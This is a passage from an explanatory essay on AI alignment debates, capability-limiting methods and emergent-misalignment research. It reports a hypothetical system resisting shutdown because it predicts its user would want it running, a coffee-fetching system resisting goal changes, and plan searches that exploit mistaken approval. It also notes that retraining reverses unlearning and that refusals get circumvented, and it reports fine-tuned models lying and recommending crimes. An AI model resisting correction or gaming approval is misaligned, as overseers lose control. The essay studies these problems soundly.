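Wei Dai saw a related problem in Christiano's use of "short-term preferences". The term covered small preferences, such as scheduling an appointment, when Christiano argued that a system would be safe, but ones as large as acquiring flexible influence when he argued that it could compete with less careful systems. Christiano replied that he had been describing different systems, and that he had never intended a narrow value learner to exceed its overseer's abilities. He saw it as one possible part of iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with AI assistants on problems too hard for her alone, and developers train a new system to reproduce what the group can do. The new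 system then becomes an assistant in the next round. He said that an agent trained only with narrow value learning probably wouldn't be both aligned and competitive. This is a large concession, because it means the overseer has to become more capable before the system can.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025) is more hopeful about systems that treat their goals as means. Someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake wouldn't care if the oven melted after the cake was done. But if she goes out to buy cocoa powder for the cake, she needs the oven to still work when she gets back. Because the cocoa is only a means, she has a reason not to ruin the eggs, the milk or anything else the cake needs. A system that treated every task as a means might also avoid damaging its users' other plans and let them correct it.

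One commenter replied that cooks who share a kitchen and want the same meal already have reasons to cooperate, so the instrumental goal may add little. It is also difficult to teach a system that a goal is only a means. For example, the game-playing agent climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there, having learned to treat a step towards the key as an end in itself.

### Helping people think

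Even if a system could not infer what people want for the distant future, Christiano thought it might help them work it out. He presumed that the mistakes people make while deliberating go against what they are trying to do at the time. For example, a manager comparing two plans might double-count a cost, and the system could correct her without any information about her deepest values. It could also give her more time, a large group of advisers and better tools. Christiano suggested that such a process could then define value, so that an outcome is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after long deliberation.

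A double-counted cost is clearly a mistake, but other cases are harder to classify. If the manager gives more weight to one patient she has met than to three she hasn't, some people would call this a bias, and others would say she has a special duty to that patient. The system can't improve her deliberation without taking a position on this question of values.

Serving people's considered preferences also conflicts with leaving them in control. Most of the deliberation that would produce those preferences will never take place, so the system has to predict its result. In later comments, Christiano said that the preferences he cared about were those a person would have on reflection, just as a chess program's considered move is the one it chooses after a long search. Dai pointed out that such a system could resist when its user tries to switch it off, because it predicts that she would want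 it to keep running if she thought about it for longer.

MIRI researchers had called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. The system in Dai's example wouldn't meet that definition. Christiano thought a system with well-calibrated judgement and a good understanding of people should be right on average when it decides not to comply. That may be true, but people most need an off switch when the system's judgement is poor.

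### Leaving the long-term plans to people

Christiano also suggested that people with capable assistants could form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. The machine would only need to help with each short-term aim. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he used "act-based" for systems that choose each action according to what the user would do, approve of or prefer. The term covers imitation learners, approval-directed agents and narrow value learners.

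He thought these systems could tolerate a good deal of error. He pictured the correct interpretation of a person's wishes at the centre of a "massive crater" of interpretations that are good enough. With any of these interpretations, the system asks the user what to do and doesn't manipulate her, so she can steer it towards what she wants.

Act-based systems also have only as much foresight as their users, as Christiano acknowledged. If people can't understand how an action serves their goals, the system doesn't take it. Users therefore have to roughly match their machines intellectually. He considered this realistic because they could consult other AI systems, delegate decisions to people they trust, and spend days on a decision that a machine could make in seconds. But if a machine works without pause and makes a decision every five seconds, a person who needs three days to judge each one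 can check only about one in 52,000. People would have to leave most of the checking to other AI systems, so those systems would need to be reliable.

Christiano was also unsure which preferences count as narrow. A chess player may want to castle, to save a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for her research team and to live a fulfilling life. He didn't know how far along this list a system could go before its errors became dangerous. He expected the arrangement to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it was then.

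MONA, a training method that Farquhar and colleagues tested in 2025, is a recent version of this idea, because an overseer supplies the foresight. A defender of approval-based training has argued that somebody has to predict an action's long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait 100 years to see whether it was good. On that view, developers have to choose whether to trust a person's forecast or the machine's.

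### Asking for instructions or predicting them

If people can't keep up with a machine's questions, the machine could predict their answers. Christiano described a similar version of a safe genie, which mostly predicts instructions instead of asking for them. He and Yudkowsky argued about it at length in the comments under Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI.

Christiano claimed that the copy could fail catastrophically only through a wrong prediction or a flaw in the original genie. He also made the stronger claim that, if the user behaved sensibly, an inaccurate prediction could cause such a failure only if it seemed obviously and badly wrong.

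He expected the copy to make mistakes, but not malignant ones. He worried about the catastrophe of a powerful system cleverly pursuing an alien goal. A system that misjudges an instruction does something its user doesn't quite want, which he thought was regrettable but similar to any other error in carrying out a task. Even a crude model of people is enough to predict that a user won't give an order that leads to her own death. He also thought a classifier could learn to flag instructions with even a 1% chance of provoking a vigorous objection, and would catch most of the truly objectionable ones.

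He set aside one exception. The system might suspect it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace its user, and then predict instructions that no real user would give.

Today's models are some evidence that a system can easily learn what people would object to. Joe Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025) argues that AI systems will plausibly acquire concepts such as helpfulness and harmlessness early in their development. Natural selection couldn't make people care directly about their genetic fitness, because for most of human history they had no such concept. AI developers are in a better position because a system may already have the concepts they want it to care about. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

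Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system searching hard enough could find a fatal plan and correctly predict that people would mistakenly approve it. He added that if someone could design a useful, powerful system that never killed anyone except through a factual error, they would have solved the whole problem in principle. He didn't think Christiano had shown how to do this.

Christiano answered that he was assuming less than that and asking only what would change if someone who already had a safe genie replaced most of its questions to people with predictions of their answers. This narrows the dispute. If the original genie searches for proposals that people will approve by mistake, it is unsafe even when it asks them every time. If it doesn't, the danger has to come from the switch to predictions, for example because the new version starts choosing plans to suit its own prediction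 of approval.

In his last long reply, Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weaker claim, with conditions. He pointed out that a person might answer the hundredth question differently if the machine had only simulated the previous 99, because she wouldn't remember them. He also doubted that the systems people ought to build would predict well enough at the most critical moments.

Yudkowsky described ten barrels to explain how a sensible prediction can still be badly wrong. A person can look into the barrels, but a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, so the machine predicts that the person will say "red" about the tenth, which holds white balls. The machine's inference was reasonable, but the person thinks the error is absurd. Some new ethical questions might be like the tenth barrel, where earlier answers give no hint of the next one. Yudkowsky gave this as the reason to keep asking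 people.

He also worried about small errors adding up. Imagine that in any round of instructions there is a 1% chance that the user will say something important. In each round, the likeliest prediction is that she won't say it, and this is right 99% of the time. If the rounds are independent, the chance that she says it at least once in 100 rounds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a person has a 1% chance of speaking in each round, a machine that always picks the likeliest response will never predict that they speak. Choosing responses at random according to their probabilities would restore the 63% chance that they speak at least once in 100 rounds, as long as the machine had estimated the 1% correctly. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a person who had been silent for 99 rounds would be very likely to speak in the last one if it mattered, so the machine would be making an obvious error.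 But there may be no final round, and things could get gradually worse over a million simulated rounds without any single prediction looking unreasonable.

Each man's position depended on several assumptions.

| Issue | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions | Most lead to ordinary mistakes | Small ones can build up to a disaster |
| What people contribute | Abilities that early machines lack, especially in understanding other people | Also values and attitudes that better reasoning alone won't give a machine |
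| Avoiding harm | The system has to predict what its user would call harm | The system may only need to avoid needless effects and report large ones |
| Search for approval | Designers can keep a system from optimising its plans to avoid objections | Other pressures in a powerful system may produce that search anyway |

The second row shows why they disagreed about removing people from the process. If people only supply abilities the machine lacks, then a machine that is better than them at everything, including understanding people, doesn't need them. Yudkowsky suggested that people might also supply other things, such as final values and a reluctance to give in to blackmail. Two machines could reason equally well and still differ on these, so making a machine smarter wouldn't determine them.

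Elsewhere on Arbital, Christiano wrote that he thought researchers could turn almost all of these problems into ordinary learning problems, and that they should try this before solving particular ones by hand. Yudkowsky mainly worried that no one might be able to test their disagreement before the critical stage. A simple system might behave well without giving any evidence of how a much stronger one would behave.

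The MONA experiments have since tested a small part of the disagreement. The hidden signals in the loan task are a modest example of the search Yudkowsky described. They returned when the approval came from a fixed decision-maker, but their absence when the approval ignored later results supports Christiano's view that designers can sometimes prevent such a search. Neither result shows what would happen with a system far more capable than its overseer.

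### Whether a small task is easier to specify

Yudkowsky argues for the genie partly because he thinks low impact is easier to specify than human values. Some researchers have questioned this, usually with the example of a machine that has to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. The strawberry and the plate are easy to describe, but which side effects are undesirable depends on much of what people care about. By contrast, one researcher argued, "whatever this agent values" may have a short mathematical definition. A system that could apply that definition to its user wouldn't need a separate list of bad side effects.

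A short definition doesn't always make something easy to find, though. "The combination to the hospital's safe" is a short description, but it doesn't tell you the combination. Yudkowsky made a similar point in reply, arguing that developers would have to infer people's values from choices made in ordinary situations, then apply them to options that only a very intelligent system could create. They couldn't fully check the results against people's judgements, because such a system could deceive or harm the judges.

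The researcher proposed that the system identify its user as a process that was already running before the system started, and infer her values from that process. Nothing the system did to her later could then change the values it inferred. This deals with one kind of cheating, but the researcher acknowledged that the definitions it needs, such as which processes count as agents, are far from simple.

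The kind of error also matters, because two estimates of people's values could both be called 95% accurate when only one is reasonably safe to optimise. If an estimate is wrong by at most 5% everywhere, a system using it should still make fairly good plans. If it is right about 95% of possible outcomes but hugely overrates the rest, a maximiser will probably choose one of the overrated outcomes.

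Defenders of task systems also argue that time may be short. Even if human values turn out to have the simpler definition, the first people to build AGI may have only months or a few years before somebody else builds a dangerous one. One defender thought nobody could get a system to work out and act on humanity's considered values that quickly, but that a limited task might be possible. The researcher who preferred learning values hoped the theory would be ready before AGI arrived. Their disagreement is therefore partly about how fast alignment research will progress, not just about which definition is simpler.

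### Following instructions

Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) updates the case for a system that does what people tell it. Developers already train language models to follow instructions, and also for other aims such as refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. Herd expects instruction-following to be the main aim for the first AGI because it is the default choice when time is short and it lets the builders keep control. He also thinks it is probably easier than teaching a system human values.

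Training a system to complete its latest instruction can give it a reason to resist the next one. If its strongest goal is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal before the coffee arrives. Herd suggested ranking the goals, with accepting future instructions above completing the current one. But a system whose top goal was to receive future instructions would have a reason to avoid being shut down, so he would rank obeying a shutdown order above both. He called this approach uncomfortably close to a clumsy hack, though he thought developers might well try it.

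Even a system with the right ranking could carry out foolish or malicious orders. If it could remember its conclusions about how to interpret its goals, its behaviour might also drift from what its developers intended. He found this drift harder to predict when training had given the system several competing aims. One commenter argued that a system must already understand and apply human values to refuse harmful orders well. Another thought that a system that perfectly understood and followed what its user meant might be equivalent to one that shared her values.

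Herd's answer is to treat instruction-following as temporary, so the system would only have to be reliable enough to help researchers solve the harder problem of teaching AI systems human values. He would also have the system state the likely results of a major request before carrying it out, so that its user could reconsider. He described launching an AGI this way as quite a gamble, and said he would rather people weren't building one yet.

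## Limiting what the system is able to do

A system that follows instructions can still do harm if someone gives it a harmful one or if it stops obeying. Developers could guard against both by building a system that lacks the skills to cause such harm. Yudkowsky described the aim as "don't run the search", as opposed to running a dangerous search and ensuring that its answer is safe.

As he warned, a general system is difficult to limit because it has no separate module for each subject. Engineers would need to understand its inner processes well enough to see which abilities are naturally separable. An expected-utility maximiser would seek resources even without "drive" or "emotion", although removing these is a popular suggestion for making a machine less ambitious.

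Today's models are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. Developers don't normally assign subjects to particular parameters, so they can't remove a model's knowledge of virology by looking up the virology parameters and deleting them.

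The table compares five ways around this. Elicitation means trying to bring out abilities that a model doesn't show by default, such as by training it further. If a little elicitation brings a skill back, the developer probably hid the skill rather than removing it.

| Route | What the developer takes away | What else suffers | How the limit holds up under elicitation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
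| Training on narrow data | All other data | Skills that are easier to learn alongside others | Well, because the model never had the missing skills | One training run, and enough data for the task |
| Pruning or distillation | Neurons, or the original model altogether | Some accuracy on the task | Mixed results in toy networks | A general model, plus retraining |
| Unlearning | Good performance on one subject | Some nearby knowledge | Badly | A little extra training |
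| Filtering | Text about one subject | Nearby subjects | Better than unlearning, though enough new data restores the skill | One full training run for each version |
| Removable parts | The parameters that learned a subject | A little general performance | About as well as filtering, in small models | One more complicated training run for many versions |

### Training on narrow data

The invented pharmacy's forecasting program would learn only from the hospital's own records, so nobody would have to remove chemistry or persuasion from it. Restricting the training data in this way is the simplest way to limit a system, but it fails if a network can learn the task only by learning other things too. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built an artificial task to show how that can happen.

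The task uses parity, which is 1 if a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. Some digits, called control bits, specify which job the network should do, and the rest are task bits. Suppose a small version has two control bits and four task bits, and the task bits are 1 0 1 1.

| Control bits | Job | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | A | 1 0 | 1 (odd) |
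| 0 1 | B | 1 1 | 0 (even) |
| 1 1 | A and B together | 1 0 1 1 | 1 (odd) |

A network that can already do A and B only has to combine their answers. Here, only one of the two answers is 1, so the total is odd. A network trained only on the combined task has to learn from examples that all four digits matter.

The real experiment had 64 task bits, four simple jobs that each used four different bits, and a composite job that used all 16 of those bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network also can't easily find the 16 bits one at a time, because a guess based on 15 of them is right only half the time.

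When the researchers trained networks on all five jobs, 27 of 40 learned the composite one within 2 billion examples, most of them within about 200 million, even though four-fifths of their training was on the other jobs. When the researchers trained networks on the composite job alone, none of the 40 learned it in 2 billion examples. With one hidden layer of neurons instead of two, only 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and they learned much more slowly. This fits the researchers' explanation that the first layer learns the simple jobs and the second combines them.

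Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in real work. They note that developers don't have to train a self-driving car on a huge collection of text. The experiment therefore shows that narrow training can fail, but not how often. It is unlikely to fail for forecasting demand for medicines, since statisticians have long done that from sales records alone. But a network that has to read suppliers' letters can't learn English from those letters alone, because a dozen a week comes to only 624 a year.

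### Shrinking a general model

A developer who can't train a narrow model from scratch might cut down a general one. One way is pruning, or deleting parts of the network. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the wanted task, deleted the lowest-scoring neurons, and then trained the remaining network a little more to repair the damage. Another is distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" network assigns to each possible answer.

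Pruning doesn't always separate skills cleanly, because different skills can share neurons. Researchers found this in networks that had learned two unrelated groups of parity tasks. They pruned each network as much as they could while still being able to restore one group, and often they could partly restore the other group as well. The amount of sharing depended on the random numbers each network had started with.

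Extra training before pruning helped. For 10,000 steps, the researchers trained on the wanted job alone and reduced this total:

loss on the wanted job + *λ* × Σ √(sum of the squares of one neuron's weights)

A neuron's weights are the parameters that connect it to other neurons, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty treats each neuron's weights as a group, so it pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted job needs them. Afterwards the researchers could prune more heavily, and they couldn't restore the unwanted job at any level of pruning.

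They then tried a more natural task, recognising only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numbers. The starting network knew all ten digits, and the smaller one had to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Those two methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but heavy pruning could produce even smaller networks.

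Pruning also did best when the researchers turned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model from Meta, into a model for predicting Python code. The comparison counted only the new training data and left out Meta's original training of the general model, so it applies to developers who already have a general model. The researchers called the result tentative, partly because they hadn't tuned the settings for each size of model.

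In the Python test, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those with the lowest scores, once the pruned models had been trained for a while. If Python had its own neurons and the scores had found them, random deletion should have done more lasting damage. Michaud and colleagues used a simple scoring method, so a better one might still find some separation. But their result is what one would expect from Yudkowsky's warning about missing modules.

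The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the even-digit networks could still recognise odd digits, or what the pruned Llama models could do besides predict Python. These questions matter most for safety. A smaller model isn't necessarily narrower, so the digit and Python results are evidence that pruning is efficient, but not that it removes unwanted skills.

How far a developer can shrink a general model without weakening it may depend on why the model is general. If it has learned many separate procedures, a developer should in principle be able to copy out the ones a task needs. If it instead applies a single method of reasoning to everything, an equally strong narrow version may be hard to make. Michaud and colleagues leave open which explanation is right.

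### Training a finished model to forget

Unlearning keeps the network whole and trains it to do badly on a chosen subject while still doing well on others. It takes relatively little compute because the developer starts with a finished model. However, a little more training on the subject often restores the ability, which suggests that unlearning mostly blocks access to the knowledge rather than removing it.

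*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning a subject with never teaching it. After unlearning was used to suppress biology in a model trained on Wikipedia, 50 steps of further training brought its knowledge of biology back to the level of an ordinary model. A model trained without any articles labelled as biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment needed 350 steps to reach that level.

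Other common safeguards leave the ability in place. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate programs to screen questions and answers. These measures restrict what users get from a model, but people keep finding ways around them. Anyone who has downloaded the model can also switch off the screening and retrain the model to comply. Fine-tuning a general model for one job doesn't reliably remove its other skills either, and can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

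### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Before training a model, developers can filter its training data by running a classifier, a program that sorts text by subject, and removing whatever it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on openly downloadable models by filtering out text related to biological hazards. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after training.

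Filters also remove harmless text. According to Shilov and colleagues, one classifier from that project caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because a document can mix subjects. If an article about indoor farming mentions salmonella in a single sentence, the filter has to either remove the whole article or keep that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge while keeping the science around it.

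The researchers trained a small classifier to mark medical tokens, then used the marks in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the marked tokens as context but doesn't learn to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Token removal had by far the larger effect. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. In both cases, the gap grew with model size.

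Those figures could exaggerate how much medical knowledge the models lacked, because loss masking directly stops a model from learning to predict medical words. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave the largest models multiple-choice questions from medical exams. On two exams, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Their written answers were often confused, and one model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

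The researchers then trained the models on medical articles to measure how much text each needed to match the unfiltered model. The model with token removal needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with unlearning, while the model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two projects used different subjects, filters and models, and compared filtering with different safeguards, so neither figure is a general measure of how well filtering lasts.

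When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything that looks even slightly medical, but this removes more useful text, so the model needs extra training to learn other subjects well. In their tests, stricter filters made the models worse at everything.

A model that knows no medicine can still learn to recognise and refuse medical questions. After refusal training, the model with token removal refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The model with document filtering, however, refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn when a model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology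 from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

Filtering might also stop becoming more effective as models grow. A much larger model could learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from documents it finds with a search tool. Users can also paste the missing text into a question. Rathi and Radford therefore recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

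### Giving a subject its own parameters

Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text before training. Shilov and colleagues tried selective gradient masking, which can tolerate missing more of that text. Gradients determine how training changes each parameter to reduce the loss. The researchers set aside a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject and controlled which gradients took effect.

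| Text | While the model predicts | While it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All parameters take part | Only the set-aside parameters change |
| Labelled as another subject | The set-aside parameters stay off | Only the other parameters change |
| Unlabelled | All parameters take part | All parameters can change |

At the end, the developer zeroes out the set-aside parameters. In effect, the method creates in advance the separate module that Yudkowsky said a general system wouldn't have.

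The method can still work when some text on the subject is unlabelled. Such text can change any parameter, but once the set-aside parameters have begun to specialise in the subject, it mostly changes those. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues saw signs of it when they fed test passages to a trained model without any masking and measured which parameters the gradients would have changed most.

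They tested how much Spanish still leaked into the rest of the network by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the set-aside parameters, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

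The Wikipedia model was larger, with 254 million parameters, and its labels came from Wikipedia's own automatic classifier. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data. Masking also slowed general learning by as much as losing 5% or 6% of the computing would have. The masked model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered one. Part of this resistance to relearning may come from the masked model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues found that its recovery in the later stages was much like that of a less strictly filtered model of similar general ability.

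These models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only loss. Lower loss on biology text usually indicates more knowledge of biology, but the tests didn't measure what a person could do using the models.

### Modules that developers can switch on and off

A hospital laboratory may need a model that knows virology, even if the public version doesn't. With filtering, a developer would have to train the two versions separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which produces many versions from one training run. Each version has a capability profile, the set of abilities it is meant to have.

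GRAM changes the parts of a language model known as MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Every block gets a large core that is always on and one small module for each restricted subject. Its output is the sum of whatever is on:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the block's input, and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

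Each training step uses a batch of text, and the batch's label determines what happens.

1. If the batch is about a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module work together to make predictions. The module always learns from the result. The core and the other shared parameters learn from it only some of the time, with a probability the developer chooses.
2. If the batch is general text, the core makes predictions and learns from them. Some of the time, the program also switches on a random module, which learns too. This teaches the core to work well whether or not a module is on.

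The probability in the first step controls how separate the knowledge of each subject stays. At 0, the core never learns directly from virology papers, but it also misses anything in them that would help with other subjects. At 1, the core learns from all of them, so removing the module removes less of the virology knowledge.

Roland and colleagues measured these effects with a compute ratio. They trained an ordinary model on all the data and recorded its loss on each subject as training went on. For any other model, they looked up the step at which the ordinary model had reached the same loss:

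compute ratio = step at which the ordinary model reached this loss / the ordinary model's total steps

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and a model without the virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000. The model without the module then has a compute ratio of 0.6 for virology. Ideally the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for subjects the developer removes. Much of what helps to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that the model knows 60% of virology.

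The researchers first tested GRAM on 2 million computer-written children's stories. They made four of the 48 topics removable, including alien encounters. One prompt described a boy who woke to a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued the story with a glowing alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The table gives the average compute ratios. The adapters were small sets of extra parameters, one for each topic, added to a finished model that had learned only from the other 44 topics. The last column shows the ratios for removed topics after the researchers tried to restore those topics with a little training.

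| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's ratios were close to filtering's in every column, while unlearning was almost completely reversed. The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, because a story about aliens has a lot in common with other stories. A separate test varied how often training on the removable topics updated the shared parameters. Always updating them, rather than never, raised the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

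The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. They were trained on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM and the adapters both performed about as well as separate filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Further training again reversed most of the effect of unlearning. This training used only about half a million tokens from each removed subject, so it represents an attacker with limited means. The researchers expect that someone with much more data could partly restore even a subject that a developer had filtered out.

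GRAM's virology performance held steady with all four modules on, whereas the adapters generally interfered with one another when a user needed several subjects at once. Four modules that work in any combination give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles from one training run.

GRAM also handled missing labels better. In a test with a 400-million-parameter model, the researchers removed half the labels. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general, and their average compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM's was 0.60, which the researchers attribute to absorption, as in selective gradient masking. Its ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Handling missing labels is probably GRAM's most useful advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

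### Larger models and lower costs

Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and measured the profile that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects but stayed close to it in general performance. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger ones learn more that is specific to each subject.

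GRAM's largest model did better on virology than the trend predicted, but probably not because of its scale. Large training runs add up gradients from several small batches before changing the parameters. In the smaller GRAM models, gradients from general text mixed with those meant for the modules and weakened what the modules learned. The researchers compensated by training the models on extra text about the restricted subjects. At 5 billion parameters, they kept the gradients apart but still included the extra text. In a test with a 200-million-parameter model, keeping the gradients apart raised the ratio for kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio for removed ones.

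They also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at smaller sizes. So the evidence that removal improves with scale is weakest at the sizes closest to those of the models people use.

GRAM saves computing when a developer wants several versions of a model. The 800-million-parameter test had five profiles, one with no restricted subject and four with one each. Filtering needed five training runs, while GRAM needed only one, which took the same computing as an ordinary run and so a fifth of the total for filtering. Covering all 16 combinations of subjects would take 16 filtered models. But a developer who will release only one version saves no computing with GRAM, and filtering is simpler.

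The adapters saved just as much. They may be the easier choice when the labels are good and each user needs only one subject. Roland and colleagues caution, however, that the small collections of specialist text they used suited adapters. Nobody yet knows how either method would be affected by the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, which could strengthen or weaken the separation.

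Deleting a module limits a system more firmly than turning it off. If a company deletes the virology module before publishing a model, people who download the model would need data and computing power to restore that ability. If the company instead runs the complete model on its own computers and leaves the module off for most customers, the module works more like a permission. An employee could quickly turn it on, and a thief who copied the whole model would get the virology module too.

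### Removing skills that aren't subjects

All the methods for removing a subject need examples of what to remove. These are easy to identify for virology, which has its own journals, and for Spanish, which has its own words. Deception, persuasion and long-term planning aren't confined to a distinct set of texts. People persuade one another in novels, advertisements, court judgments and emails, so a filter that removed all persuasion would leave little to train on. Rathi and Radford describe a related problem with their own classifier, which finds text about medicine rather than the text that most improves a model's medical ability, some of which may not look medical.

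Even a clearly defined subject can overlap with one that users need. Roland and colleagues note that making vaccines takes some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons. They say that when two abilities overlap this much, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

The invented pharmacy doesn't have this problem as long as it uses the forecasting program, which can't write text. Suppose it later wanted a language model to read suppliers' letters. It couldn't afford to train one, but it could ask a vendor for a version without knowledge of virology or cybersecurity. That version would be less useful to an employee planning an attack. But to find the real delivery date in a letter, it would still have to understand promises, excuses and deadlines, and a model that understands those has much of what it needs to write a misleading letter. The hospital could prevent it from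 sending letters by not giving it an email account.

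## Testing whether a system is as narrow as claimed

Even if the vendor of the hypothetical hospital's letter-reading model shows that the model fails virology exams, it could still be less narrow than it looks. Training it to read letters might have changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects, or it might take actions outside its task to complete it, and researchers have seen both happen.

### Narrow training with broad effects

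In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o and other chat models on 6,000 ordinary requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

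*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, they contained the same insecure code, but users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the teaching version used the same code, the flaws alone can't have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suspected that it depended on whether the answers implied bad intentions. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who writes a flawed example for a class.

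*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers about any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and are harder to notice when checking the data.

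The effect also appeared when OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, was trained with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader gave only a score, so o3-mini wasn't copying another model's misaligned text.

How often a model misbehaves depends on the model, the training data and the test. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on 24 open-ended prompts, such as an offer to grant it a wish. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 26% after fine-tuning on bad security advice.

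*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data had misalignment rates of 27%, 35% and 27% respectively on 168 prompts outside those subjects. Wang and colleagues cite another project in which a 14-billion-parameter model reached 40%, with 99% of its answers coherent.

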